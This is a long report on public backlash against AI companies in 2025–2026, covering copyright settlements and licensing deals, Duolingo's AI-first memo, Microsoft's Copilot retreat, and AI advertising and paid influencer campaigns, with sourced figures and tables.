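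HarperCollins's fee bought permission to train, whereas Anthropic's payment settles the authors' claims over past copying. They can still sue over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards and over text that Claude produces. Anthropic must destroy its pirated copies. It stated that none of its commercially released models had trained on the two collections, so the money is compensation for downloading and keeping the books rather than for using them in Claude. Some objectors asked for a licensing scheme, credit in Claude's answers or an end to training on scanned books, but Martínez-Olguín ruled that these demands went beyond what the settlement could provide.

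If other courts follow Alsup's ruling, AI companies will have less reason to pay $5,000 for a licence, because they can buy a second-hand copy for a few dollars and scan it. They may still prefer a licence because it gives them clean digital files and certainty in countries with stricter rules. But the case ended before an appeals court could review the ruling, and other American judges do not have to follow it.

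Martínez-Olguín called the response of the class "overwhelmingly favorable", noting that rights holders had claimed 91.3% of the books and that only 350 valid opt-outs arrived in time. That rate is unusually high for a class action, but it counts books, and a single publisher can claim thousands. Filing a claim was also free, and people can accept money for a wrong without forgiving it. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own lawsuits, including the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, whom the judge allowed to leave the settlement late. By early September 2026 there were also three notices of appeal, two from law firms that want part of the fees and one from a class member who objected to the size of the payouts and the exclusion of unregistered books.

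### Sora 2 and the Disney deal

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, the successor to the video generator that artists had leaked in 2024, along with an app for sharing the videos. Living people had to opt in before anyone could put their likeness in a video, but users could generate fictional characters unless the owner objected. Cartoon Brew reported that characters from *Dragon Ball Z*, *Rick and Morty* and *SpongeBob SquarePants* soon turned up in videos, while talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out.

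OpenAI reversed the policy three days after launch. In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised rights holders more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to forbid their use. He also offered a share of revenue to owners who allowed it, without naming a rate. Illustrators had won only an opt-out from Stability AI, but studios got a better default from OpenAI, probably because they had the means to sue over characters that anyone could recognise on screen. OpenAI took longer to restrict videos of dead celebrities such as Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers, and did so only after an outcry from their estates and an actors' union, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026).

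On 11 December 2025 Disney became the first big company to license characters for Sora. It announced a three-year agreement covering more than 200 characters, from Mickey Mouse to Darth Vader, and said it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The agreement excluded actors' faces and voices. Disney owns its animated characters outright, so it could license them without asking the people who had drawn them. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), OpenAI was to pay for the licence entirely in warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price.

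The partnership between OpenAI and Disney lasted just over three months. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it would drop Sora and wind down the agreement, which the companies had announced before they negotiated the final contracts. The app closed on 26 April. OpenAI said this was because demand for computing power was growing and its video researchers would concentrate on robotics, while The Wall Street Journal reported that the app was losing popularity, according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*. Disney said it would keep working with AI platforms. Hollywood's unions had disliked the deal from the beginning, according to Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere* (2026), but it collapsed for OpenAI's own commercial reasons, and there is no sign that protest had much to do with it.

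### The British fight over opt-out

In Britain, the argument between opt-out and opt-in was about whether and how to change copyright law. In December 2024 the government asked the public about four options: leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, let AI companies copy works freely for training, or let them do so unless the owner opted out. It preferred the last option.

Elton John, Paul McCartney and many well-known authors campaigned against it. The House of Lords took up their cause during debate on a data bill, which the two Houses sent back and forth until the government agreed to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026).

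Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) reported that the government received 11,520 responses to its questions and that only 3% of respondents backed the opt-out. That figure doesn't measure general public opinion, because most responses came from the creative industries and many repeated template letters that campaigners had circulated. It does show that the government had few allies on the other side of the debate. Some AI companies and researchers also disliked the proposal, because they thought it stricter than the rules in competing countries.

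In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers gave up their preference for the opt-out and said they would not change copyright law until they had better evidence. They repeated this in August 2026 in reply to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asks for a law requiring AI companies to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, wrote to a minister to ask who was now responsible for the subject and when the government would open a consultation on digital replicas that it had planned for the summer (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

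The campaigners achieved more than the illustrators by stopping a rule that they expected to harm them. But they have not won disclosure or payment, and developers often train their models in countries with looser laws, according to the report. Australia was still weighing a similar opt-out in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

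### Partners, or a split between the paid and the unpaid?

The record companies that made deals with AI firms had objected to the unpaid use of their property, not to generative AI itself, so payment did not change their position. Universal sued Udio and then agreed to build a service with it, and Warner reached a similar agreement with Suno. Disney was suing Midjourney when it signed with OpenAI, and the Authors Guild was suing OpenAI when the Guild's chief executive spoke in favour of the HarperCollins deal. She wanted licensing to become normal practice so that courts would not treat training as fair use.

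Each deal also ended the dispute with only one company. Sony, the only major label without a Udio deal, sued Udio again in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*). Two months later Universal, which had partnered with Udio, joined Sony in a new case against Suno. The labels argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno's chief executive says the models contain no data from either label.

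There is better evidence that the money split institutions from the individuals whose work they licensed. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union of instrumental players, sued Universal and Warner over their alleged licensing of music to Suno and Udio, according to Paste Magazine's *Musicians union sues UMG and Warner Music over AI use* (2026). Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) described the suit as a fight between artists and the companies that represent them. As soon as Universal and Udio announced their deal, the Music Artists Coalition, an advocacy group, had asked what would happen when several songwriters or performers on one track disagreed about AI training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*.

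Authors have fallen out with their publishers in much the same way. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles in the Anthropic settlement, and half the payment on each would total about $21 million. When Victoria Strauss of Writer Beware posted this figure, authors replied angrily that publishers were getting rich from the theft of other people's work. Without the publishers' claims and records, though, some of these authors might have received nothing.

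But payment does not predict very well who is satisfied and who is angry. Kibblesmith objected to an offer of money, and many of the authors who complained about Bloomsbury are due a cheque from a settlement that other authors wrote to the court to support. Most of the visual artists surveyed in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* had not chosen payment.

People's reactions seem to depend more on how much say they had in the deal. Rasenberger praised HarperCollins for letting each author decide, while the coalition complained to Universal largely about control and consent. This evidence is limited to two deals and a few spokespeople, and authors who post about their publishers are probably angrier than those who do not.

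Whether people get a say in licensing their work for AI training depends mostly on who owns the copyright. A novelist can usually refuse a licence, but a Wall Street Journal staff reporter cannot, and neither can most screenwriters, because the studio owns the script. Reporters and screenwriters depend on what their unions can negotiate. So far, the screenwriters' union has won the right to be notified when scripts are licensed for training and to ask for talks.

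## Unwanted AI features: Duolingo, Windows and partial retreats

Ordinary customers have no copyright to license and no union to call a strike, but they can complain, make fun of a company or leave when it turns to AI. Customers of Duolingo and Microsoft did all three. Both companies made some concessions, but neither gave up its plans for AI.

### Duolingo's "AI-first" memo

Duolingo is a language-learning app, and most people use the free version. On 28 April 2025 its co-founder and chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced in a staff memo that the company would be "AI-first", and posted the memo on LinkedIn. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, reprinted its main rules. Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. Managers would consider AI use in hiring and performance reviews, and a team could add staff only if it could not automate more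 of its work.

Von Ahn argued that without AI the company would need decades to produce enough lessons for more learners. He also wrote that he would rather "take occasional small hits on quality than move slowly", according to CX Dive, a customer service trade publication.

People called for a boycott on social media, especially TikTok, and some long-time users wrote that they were deleting the app. The memo was about staffing and announced no feature that users would have to put up with. Critics objected to how the company planned to treat its workers, and presumably also to the prospect of worse lessons.

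Stephanie Liu, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that she had seen nothing in the memo about how AI would help anyone learn a language. That is a little harsh, since von Ahn did say that learners would get more material sooner, though he also admitted in the memo that quality might slip. Terra Higginson of Info-Tech Research Group, another research firm, advised the company to talk about giving employees the best tools. This would have been persuasion, since it would have changed nothing for a contractor about to lose work.

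### What von Ahn took back

Von Ahn also tried persuasion first. On 23 May, after weeks of complaints from inside and outside the company, he published a clarification (Davis, 2025, *‘Continuing to Hire’*). In a passage that Willison quoted, he wrote that he did not see AI as replacing employees and that Duolingo was hiring as fast as before. In August he added that the company did not plan to lay off full-time staff, while the number of contractors would go up and down with its needs (Fortune, 2025). He reassured employees but did not withdraw the memo's plainest threat, which had been to contractors.

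The one rule he is known to have dropped also concerned employees. In April 2026 von Ahn said on a podcast that Duolingo no longer counted AI use in performance reviews, according to Munis (2026), in *‘I’m not going to force you’*. Staff had asked whether he wanted them to use AI for its own sake, and he concluded that the rule pushed them to use it where it did not fit. He also said that AI was not consistently reliable at writing stories for Duolingo, which is close to what worried learners had said a year earlier.

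Meanwhile, Duolingo put more AI into its app. Its Video Call feature, in which learners practise speaking with an AI character, was at first available only in Max, the most expensive subscription. Each call cost Duolingo about 30 cents. After Duolingo switched to mostly open models, which companies can run without paying the developer, the cost fell to well under one cent. Duolingo is now closing Max and has moved Video Call to a cheaper subscription with about ten times as many users, according to *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Sanders, 2026).

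### Did users come back to Duolingo?

Von Ahn said that the memo had lost Duolingo users. Between April and June 2025, the number of people using Duolingo each day was 40% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of what the company had expected. He told investors that this was "because I said some stuff about AI" without giving enough context, and that the weakness was mainly among younger people in the United States and Canada. An English-language TikTok campaign could plausibly have affected that group, but a chief executive also has reason to blame a problem that will soon pass. He said the damage was already "in the past", and that Duolingo had stopped its edgy social media posts to improve how people felt about the company.

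Even so, growth kept slowing, to 36% in the next quarter, when Duolingo (2025) announced that it had passed 50 million daily users, and to 30% in the last quarter of the year. In its letter to shareholders, Duolingo said it would accept lower profits in 2026 to win users faster. Quartr's *Duolingo (DUOL) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives the company's growth forecast for that year as about 20%. But growth reached 23% in the spring, as Sriram reported for Reuters, and 29% in the summer, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). The table's user counts for spring 2024 and spring 2025 are calculated from later counts and growth rates.

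| Quarter | Daily users (millions) | Growth over a year | Source for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | about 34 | 60% | CX Dive |
| April–June 2025 (after the memo) | about 48 | 40% | CX Dive |
| July–September 2025 | just over 50 | 36% | Duolingo |
| October–December 2025 | 52.7 | 30% | Duolingo |
| January–March 2026 | – | 21% | Quartr |
| April–June 2026 | 58.7 | 23% | Sriram |
| July–September 2026 | 64.9 | 29% | 24/7 Wall St. |

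The percentages exaggerate the slowdown because each year's growth started from a larger number. Duolingo added about 13 million daily users in the year to June 2024 and about 14 million in the year to June 2025, which includes the two months after the memo. If the memo reduced growth by three percentage points that spring, Duolingo had around a million fewer daily users as a result. That would be a large effect for a boycott, though the app was still gaining users quickly.

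Growth was weakest later, when Duolingo added only about 11 million daily users in the year to June 2026. It added nearly 15 million in the year to September. Lingering anger over the memo could explain part of the dip, but so could changes to the free version. Von Ahn told investors in November 2026 that Duolingo would not "further" degrade it, which suggests it had become more annoying to use.

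He credited most of the recovery to hundreds of experiments a week on the app's design, which made people more likely to keep using it. Partnerships with two video games also brought in users, and the company spends heavily on advertising. None of this has much to do with the memo. We also can't tell from the worldwide totals whether the young Americans and Canadians who left are the ones who returned. The safest conclusion is that the protest did no lasting damage visible in user numbers, and that Duolingo recovered without giving in on contractors or taking AI out of its lessons.

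### Copilot and "Microslop"

Microsoft's customers had a more direct complaint, because the AI appeared on their own computers. The company had spent years adding Copilot, its AI assistant, to Windows, Office and other products without letting people opt out, according to Good's *“Microslop” memes take over social media after Microsoft CEO pushes back*.

At the end of 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in a post about his hopes for AI in the coming year that people needed to "get beyond the arguments of slop vs sophistication". He did not address the complaints about Copilot, and within days social media users responded by calling the company "Microslop". Windows Central's *“Microslop” trends on social media* compared this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to play something down draws more attention to it.

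The mockery was partly about quality. Windows Central, a news site whose readers are mostly Windows enthusiasts, complained that AI editing in the Photos app and automatic subtitles in Microsoft's video editor "straight up don't work". It also took Nadella's remark about "societal permission" as an admission that AI did not yet have it. Microsoft was also making promises to towns near its data centres that winter.

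Microsoft then made things worse by banning the word "Microslop" from its official Copilot server on Discord, a chat platform. After users found ways around the ban, the company lifted it but moderated the server more strictly, according to *Microslop* (2026), an article in the magazine Computer Active.

### What Microsoft removed

On 20 March 2026 Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, promised to reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points" (buttons and menu items that open the assistant), starting with Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad. He made the promise in Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026), a letter that also dealt with slow file browsing, forced updates and the position of the taskbar. ITPro's *Microsoft is rolling back 'unnecessary' Copilot features on Windows* presented the cut as a response to growing pushback from customers.

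Microsoft's changes were more modest than the headlines suggested. By 1 May, it had removed the "Ask Copilot" button from Snipping Tool and Photos, according to its *Windows quality update* (2026). In Notepad, it replaced the Copilot icon with the words "Writing Tools" but kept the AI features. It made Widgets, the panel that displays weather and news, quieter, but did not mention removing Copilot from it. The company had also quietly shelved plans for Copilot in Settings and File Explorer, features most users never saw, according to a TechCrunch report that daily.dev summarised.

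None of these changes lets users turn Copilot off entirely. In the March letter, Davuluri promised controls to turn off Widgets and the list of recommended files in the Start menu, but for AI he promised only "transparency, choice and control" in general terms. The changes therefore satisfied people who found Copilot distracting in the screenshot tool, but those who wanted it gone from the whole computer only got fewer buttons.

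Many of the year's Windows improvements also took months to reach the public. Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026), a progress report from 31 July, said that volunteer testers had been receiving them and that other Windows 11 computers would start getting them in the autumn.

The protest was probably not the only reason for the retreat. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's business customers, noted that holiday sales had confirmed that neither AI features nor Copilot+ PCs, a range of computers built to run AI, helped to sell new Windows PCs. If the buttons annoyed people without increasing sales, Microsoft gave up little by removing them. Davuluri had also been talking about fixing users' "pain points" since January, according to the podcast network TWiT (2026). Users had complained about Windows long before anyone coined the nickname, so it is hard to say how much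 of this began with the memes.

### Have Windows users forgiven Microsoft?

The evidence on goodwill is anecdotal. Paul Thurrott, a columnist who has written about Windows for decades, liked what he had seen of Davuluri and wanted to believe him. But in *Trust But Verify*, written the week after the promise and before Microsoft had delivered much, he said that trust is easily lost and hard to regain, and accused the company of years of "abusing its customers". Microsoft says its testers want it to "keep going", but people who volunteer to test Windows are unusually devoted to it.

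User numbers are a weaker measure of opposition for Windows than for Duolingo. Windows 11 had more than a billion users in January 2026, as "Microslop" was spreading. A person can delete a language app in seconds, but leaving Windows usually means buying another computer or installing a different operating system, and many people use whatever their employer provides. Microsoft could lose a lot of goodwill before it lost many users, which may be why it could make a slower and smaller retreat, though its new-PC sales gave it a reason to care about the backlash.

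### Selling the off switch

Other companies saw a chance to appeal to people irritated by AI features. Vivaldi, a small browser maker, announced in August 2025 that it would not build a chatbot or automatic summaries into its browser. A year earlier, the chief executive of the drawing app Procreate had made a broader promise, saying that he hated generative AI and would keep it out of the company's products. Many illustrators welcomed the promise, which was easy for Procreate to make because it had no AI features to remove.

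Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was the first to back down. In December 2025 its new chief executive said that Firefox would become a "modern AI browser", and users protested. Mozilla promised a switch to turn off all AI features, and added it in February 2026. The switch also blocks any AI features that Mozilla adds later. Users still have to find the setting, but this takes far less work than using the registries where artists had to look up their pictures one by one. Mozilla made this concession to objectors without changing direction, and kept its AI features for everyone else.

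The search engine DuckDuckGo offers AI answers but lets people turn them off, and it also runs a separate version of its search page with no AI. In January 2026 it invited the public to vote for or against AI, and around 90% of more than 175,000 votes were against. The vote was more useful as advertising than as a poll, because anyone could take part and people who dislike AI had the most reason to.

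Image sites have a harder job because the unwanted material comes from other users. In October 2025, Pinterest, where people collect pictures for ideas, introduced a setting that lets them see fewer AI images in categories such as beauty and art. The setting does not remove them all, because software cannot reliably recognise every AI picture.

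## Television advertising and paid influencers

Microsoft and Mozilla responded to complaints by making small changes to their software. AI companies have also tried to change how people feel about their products, spending hundreds of millions of dollars on television commercials. They and their political allies have courted influencers, also called creators, who have large social media followings and can recommend AI in their own words.

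### "Dear Sydney"

During the 2024 Paris Olympics, Google advertised its chatbot Gemini with a commercial called "Dear Sydney". In it, a father who wants to help his young daughter write to her hero, the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone, asks Gemini for a letter. Fortune (2024) quoted his request, in which he tells Gemini to say "how inspiring she is" and to mention that his daughter plans to break McLaughlin-Levrone's world record. He also tells it to include the joke "sorry, not sorry", which leaves very little for the girl to write.

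Google's Olympic commercial for Gemini presented writing a child's fan letter as a chore for software, though such a letter matters to the person who receives it mainly because the child took trouble over it. Critics said the commercial encouraged parents to have their children rely on AI instead of learning to express themselves, according to an AFP report in The News International. *Google scraps its Olympic Gemini ad after viewers revolt* (Webster, 2024) reported that few commercials had ever disturbed Shelly Palmer, who teaches media at Syracuse, as much as this one. Google replied that Gemini could provide a starting point or an early draft but could never replace human creativity. On 2 August, a week after the first broadcast, it said it was taking the commercial out of its Olympic schedule.

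Paul Argenti, who studies corporate reputation at Dartmouth College, has cited an earlier Google campaign as a model of good communication, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. That campaign also showed a father writing to his daughter, but Google's product only delivered his words, whereas Gemini was supposed to come up with them.

Google said that "Dear Sydney" had tested well before it aired, and an independent rating supports this. System1, a company that rates advertisements, gave it 4.4 out of 5.9, a good score compared with other Olympic commercials. System1 praised it for highlighting women in sport and giving girls role models, so viewers may have liked the athlete and the little girl without liking the idea of an AI letter. An advertisement can also score well on average while a minority hate it, and the people who hated this one included newspaper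 columnists and professors with large audiences.

### The rise in television spending

Google kept advertising on television. Marketing Brew (2026) published estimates by the measurement company iSpot of what five AI companies spent on national commercials on linear television (scheduled channels, not streaming). The 2026 column covers only 1 January to 20 April.

| Company | All of 2025 ($ million) | To 20 April 2026 ($ million) | 2026 as a share of 2025 |
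|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 190.5 | 81.7 | 43% |
| Meta | 65.7 | 64.2 | 98% |
| OpenAI | 65.5 | 64.9 | 99% |
| Microsoft | 61.1 | 34.4 | 56% |
| Anthropic | 16.5 | 21.1 | 128% |
| Total | 399.3 | 266.3 | 67% |

Less than a third of the year had passed by 20 April, so all five companies were spending faster than in 2025. But the period includes the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, when a 30-second slot cost around $8 million. That evening could account for a good part of Anthropic's total, and spending may well have slowed afterwards. The figures also leave out online advertising, where these companies can reach people more cheaply. The $266 million comes to less than a dollar per American.

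The companies have also been hiring people to make their case to the public. Angelo (2026) reported in *Tech giants are shelling out up to $400K for AI evangelists* that Anthropic had tripled its communications team to about 80 people over several years and was offering up to $400,000 a year for a head of product communications. The average American communications director earns about $107,000.

Nicole Greene, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Marketing Brew that the companies were in a "full-on ad blitz to build trust". They also wanted more customers. OpenAI had recently missed its targets for users and revenue, and a commercial that brings in subscribers can pay for itself whatever the rest of the country thinks of AI.

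### The 2026 Super Bowl

Most of the AI commercials at the Super Bowl in February 2026 were meant to sell products. Google showed a mother and son using Gemini to picture their new home. OpenAI presented AI as a tool for people who build things, and Meta marketed AI-equipped Oakley sunglasses to athletes.

Anthropic used its first Super Bowl advertising to attack OpenAI, which had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. The commercial for Anthropic's own chatbot claimed that "Ads are coming to AI, but not to Claude" and made fun of chatbots' slow replies and robotic way of talking. The marketing professor Scott Galloway called the commercial a "seminal moment" in the contest between AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared a post about believing in a "brighter future" and wrote that the two companies had fundamentally different outlooks on AI. According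 to Fortune (2026), they had mostly avoided attacking each other in public until then.

Anthropic's commercial illustrates how selling a product can conflict with repairing a reputation. Its promise about the product gave people a reason to choose Claude and may have won customers from ChatGPT. But the joke works only if viewers already find chatbots irritating and suspect AI companies of wanting to exploit them. Viewers with no interest in either product learned mainly that one AI company thinks badly of another.

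Marketing Brew described consumers' reactions to the AI commercials at the Super Bowl as "sharply negative", but it also cited surveys showing that more people were coming to see AI tools as useful. These findings fit MIT Technology Review's idea that people resent having AI pushed on them more than they resent AI itself. However, Marketing Brew's description covers the commercials as a group, so it doesn't show which ones annoyed people or why.

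### Meta's nostalgia and Anthropic's hard questions

AI platforms have a problem with trust rather than adoption, according to Digiday's *Facing ‘AI slop’ and a trust problem, AI platforms invest* (2026). Morgan Seamark of Triggers, a brand consultancy, told Digiday that people distrust AI because it is new, and that the remedy is to "overwhelm those negative associations with new positive ones". But in Gallup's polls, Americans' opinion of AI got worse as they became more confident of their knowledge of it, which counts against his explanation.

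On 23 July 2026, Meta tried something close to Seamark's remedy when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted a one-minute film with the message that "the future is for everyone". *'Call us whatever the hell you want'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes scenes of concerts, snowboarding and laughing children, which people film and share with Meta's apps and glasses. A calm narrator says Meta is betting on people, as it did when it started Facebook 22 years earlier. The film has little to do with what AI does, but Meta has also run commercials about its data centres, which are a subject of public dispute.

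The marketing experts Osmonbekov interviewed understood the appeal of this approach but mostly doubted that it dealt with the problem. Jannine Lasaleta of Yeshiva University, who studies nostalgia, thought it clever because warm memories can make a technology people consider artificial feel more genuine. Mara Einstein of Queens College objected that the film ignored people's question about how AI will affect them when Meta builds it into everything. Ana Babic Rosario of the University of Denver suggested that Meta wanted people to judge its AI by the early Facebook rather than by the company's recent record. The week before, employees had sued Meta, alleging that it used AI to choose whom to lay off among 8,000 people and disproportionately picked workers on medical or family leave.

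Anthropic addressed the fears directly in a commercial for the football World Cup that summer. Its campaign promised "hope in hard questions", a phrase that Wilkins (2026) treated with contempt in an article about a wave of hatred toward the AI industry. Wilkins was writing for Futurism, which is very hostile to the industry, and he would probably have disliked any commercial. But his objection is hard to answer with advertising because it concerns what the companies do. Admitting that people are worried may sound more honest than showing them a snowboarder, though it gives them nothing new.

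In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, blamed the public's view of AI on a "crisis of trust" in companies and governments that goes back decades (reprinted in Willison, 2026). He did not think a "glitzy marketing campaign" would win that trust back, and called the promise that AI will cure cancer a cliché that most people find deceptive. He also denied that warnings about AI's risks, including his own, were the main cause of the hostility. Altman had taken the other side in the spring, when he dismissed Amodei's warnings about unemployment as "fear-based marketing". Each man has an interest in an explanation that doesn't blame him.

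### Creators for hire

Influencers can also help a company win trust, since someone who has followed a parenting or careers creator for years may take her advice more seriously than a commercial. Google and Microsoft have reportedly signed large contracts with individual creators to promote their AI tools. Microsoft also took a group of influencers to the 2026 Super Bowl to promote Copilot, and Anthropic reportedly held a dinner for creators to promote Claude.

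Build American AI, a non-profit organisation, wanted influencers to promote a political argument rather than a product. It belongs to the same network as Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) with backing from the AI industry. Agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about why the United States must beat China in AI. WIRED's Taylor Lorenz learned of the campaign when a marketing agency called SM4 invited her to take part, and the Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) reprinted long passages from her article.

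Build American AI gave influencers sample lines. In one, the speaker says she has "just learned" that China is trying hard to win the AI race, and that if it does, it could get her children's personal data and take American jobs. It ends: "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The organisation first sought left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle, and later also sought political commentators, business figures and men. Their followers would presumably pay little attention to a Silicon Valley investor. The message also doesn't address the objections those followers were likely to have. A mother who worries about chatbots and schoolwork hears about China's plans for her children's data, but the sample line gives her no reason to worry less about American companies.

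Some of the finished posts were milder. Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sport, said that AI helps her stay organised and that it was important to keep building it in the United States. Uche Madson told her 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI would create jobs. Both labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither named Build American AI as the sponsor.

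The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, calls the network "OpenAI-funded" in its headline. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a watchdog investigation from November 2026, ties Build American AI to OpenAI's president, Brockman, and to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Funding from Brockman is different from funding from OpenAI, but viewers of the videos learned of neither.

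Model Republic also found signs of a larger operation on the political right. For more than a year, over 80 influencers on X had posted links, mostly to pro-industry articles, through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm. The firm pays creators for each click or other action, according to earlier reporting by WIRED. Model Republic identified at least two dozen AI campaigns. Many defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China or attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", and only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. Urban Legend declined to comment, and its clients cannot be identified from the tracking links. The evidence that the influencers earned money from the posts is strong but circumstantial, and it does not show that any one company ran the operation.

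Paid influencers on the left told their followers to fear China's progress in AI, while others on the right promoted the sale of advanced chips to China. Both positions suit parts of the AI industry, but neither addresses the complaints about jobs, copyright or electricity that most opponents make.

### OpenAI's summer retreat

Around the end of July 2026, OpenAI held its first "brand trip", a free outing that a company gives influencers, hoping they will post about it. It took a group of creators to Wildflower Farms, a resort in New York's Hudson Valley, for two days. Attendees and reporters called the trip "Summer Camp" or "Summer Club". In February, OpenAI had hired Charles Porch, who had led global partnerships at Instagram.

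Cabins at the resort cost from about $2,250 to $5,400 a night, according to Cripps in *OpenAI's Influencer Retreat Flop Is a Warning for AI Brands*. The guests ate dinners made with local farm produce, painted, spent time with a beekeeper and took classes on OpenAI's tools, chiefly the newly launched ChatGPT Work. They went home with branded canvas bags and jars of honey, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI flew influencers to a nature resort to fix its image*. Andrew Yeung, who comments on the creator business, estimated the retreat's cost at $10,000 a guest. OpenAI would not say how many people it had invited, whether it had paid them or whether it expected them to post.

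Most of the guests named in SAN's *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’* already made videos about AI, technology or careers. Megan Lieu, who has 227,000 Instagram followers, gave a tour of her cabin and advised viewers who wanted similar trips to start posting on LinkedIn. The top comment on her video was "I sold my soul for a 2 night stay cabin, guys". Marisa Chentakul posted pictures of her "adult summer camp" on X. People replied that OpenAI was destroying nature, and she deleted the post.

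Other creators also accused the guests of selling out. Charlee Remitz called it immoral to go on such a trip "when people like me spent all June doing unpaid labor" to get restrictions on data centres passed. Meredith Lynch said the guests were cashing Altman's cheques at the expense of communities living with data centres. She later told Inc. that a creator dinner for Claude did not bother her in the same way, as The Week's *OpenAI’s summer camp for influencers backfires* reported. The resort felt to her like propaganda that used beautiful pictures to improve a technology's image.

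The trip's timing helped its critics. Sataua (2026), in *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead*, pointed out that OpenAI was reportedly close to a $500 billion deal for a data centre in Ohio and that New York had just imposed a one-year halt on building some AI data centres. People on X joked that OpenAI was showing its guests nature before turning it into a data centre. The resort's cost also annoyed people. Axios, in *The AI perception bubble*, noted that audiences were growing tired of influencers and displays of wealth. The clothing company Shein drew similar anger in 2023 when it flew fashion influencers to China to tour its factories, so any company with a bad reputation would probably have faced some of this hostility for an expensive influencer trip.

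The guests who defended themselves were mostly baffled. Grace McCarrick, who gives advice about work, said that her morals were "not compromised" and that she was excited about AI. On LinkedIn she wrote that she "genuinely had no idea that people were this anti-AI". She pointed out that her critics used smartphones and Amazon. She also said that women were taking more of the abuse although more men than women had gone, but Cripps wrote that most of the guests were women, and OpenAI has not published a list. Most people do use some products they disapprove of, but few accept a free holiday from the manufacturer, and her followers may have been more upset about the holiday than about her use of ChatGPT.

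Many more people saw the criticism than the guests' posts. According to Cripps, two videos criticising the trip had more than 500,000 views between them, while individual posts by guests had views in the low thousands. This compares the most popular attacks with ordinary posts, but that can't explain all of such a large gap. Some people who watched the attacks would otherwise never have heard of the retreat.

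MARKETING-INTERACTIVE's *OpenAI's first-ever influencer brand trip sparks backlash* reported that the media intelligence firm CARMA classed 59% of online conversation about the trip as positive, 26.1% as negative and the rest as neutral. These figures contradict the evidence of a backlash less than they seem to, because they measure shares of conversation rather than shares of viewers. A cheerful caption that hardly anyone read might count as much as an angry video that reached hundreds of thousands. CARMA could also have misread sarcasm, such as a reply to Chentakul that called the trip "totally cool and not evil at all!!" Still, its result is a reason not to assume that everyone who heard about the trip hated it.

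OpenAI did not apologise. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the event was about education and that the company welcomed "healthy debate" (Quartz, 2026). It reportedly planned a second retreat on the West Coast. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT* reported on 23 September that the company was increasing its use of influencers. The company may have ignored the lesson, or it may have judged its success by new users of ChatGPT Work and cared less about the views of people who would never subscribe.

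### What the law makes influencers disclose

American law is much stricter about paid praise for a product than about paid political opinions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on deceptive advertising, explains the rules in its Endorsement Guides. Anyone who recommends a product must clearly disclose a connection to the seller if the audience would not expect it and it could affect how much they trust the recommendation. Such connections include fees, free products, travel and hotel rooms. The disclosure should be in the post itself and hard to miss, and the FTC can act against the company as well as the creator.

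A guest at OpenAI's retreat who recommended ChatGPT Work would therefore have had to disclose the free stay, even if OpenAI had paid no fee and asked for no posts. Lieu clearly identified the host, announcing "a two-day brand trip with none other than OpenAI". According to The Next Web, another guest changed the description of the trip to time with "a tech company" and then deleted the OpenAI video. A post that praised the product but hid that OpenAI was the host could have broken the rule.

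The guides apply to advertising for goods and services. A video urging Americans to beat China sells neither, so it falls largely outside the FTC's power over commerce, and the Constitution protects political speech more strongly than advertising. Election law covers only part of the gap. The Federal Election Commission requires political committees to report their spending and to put notices on some paid election advertisements, but it has not required influencers to label paid political posts. California and Texas have rules for some of these posts, but such rules mainly concern candidates and ballot measures, which a mother saying she is on "Team USA" does not mention.

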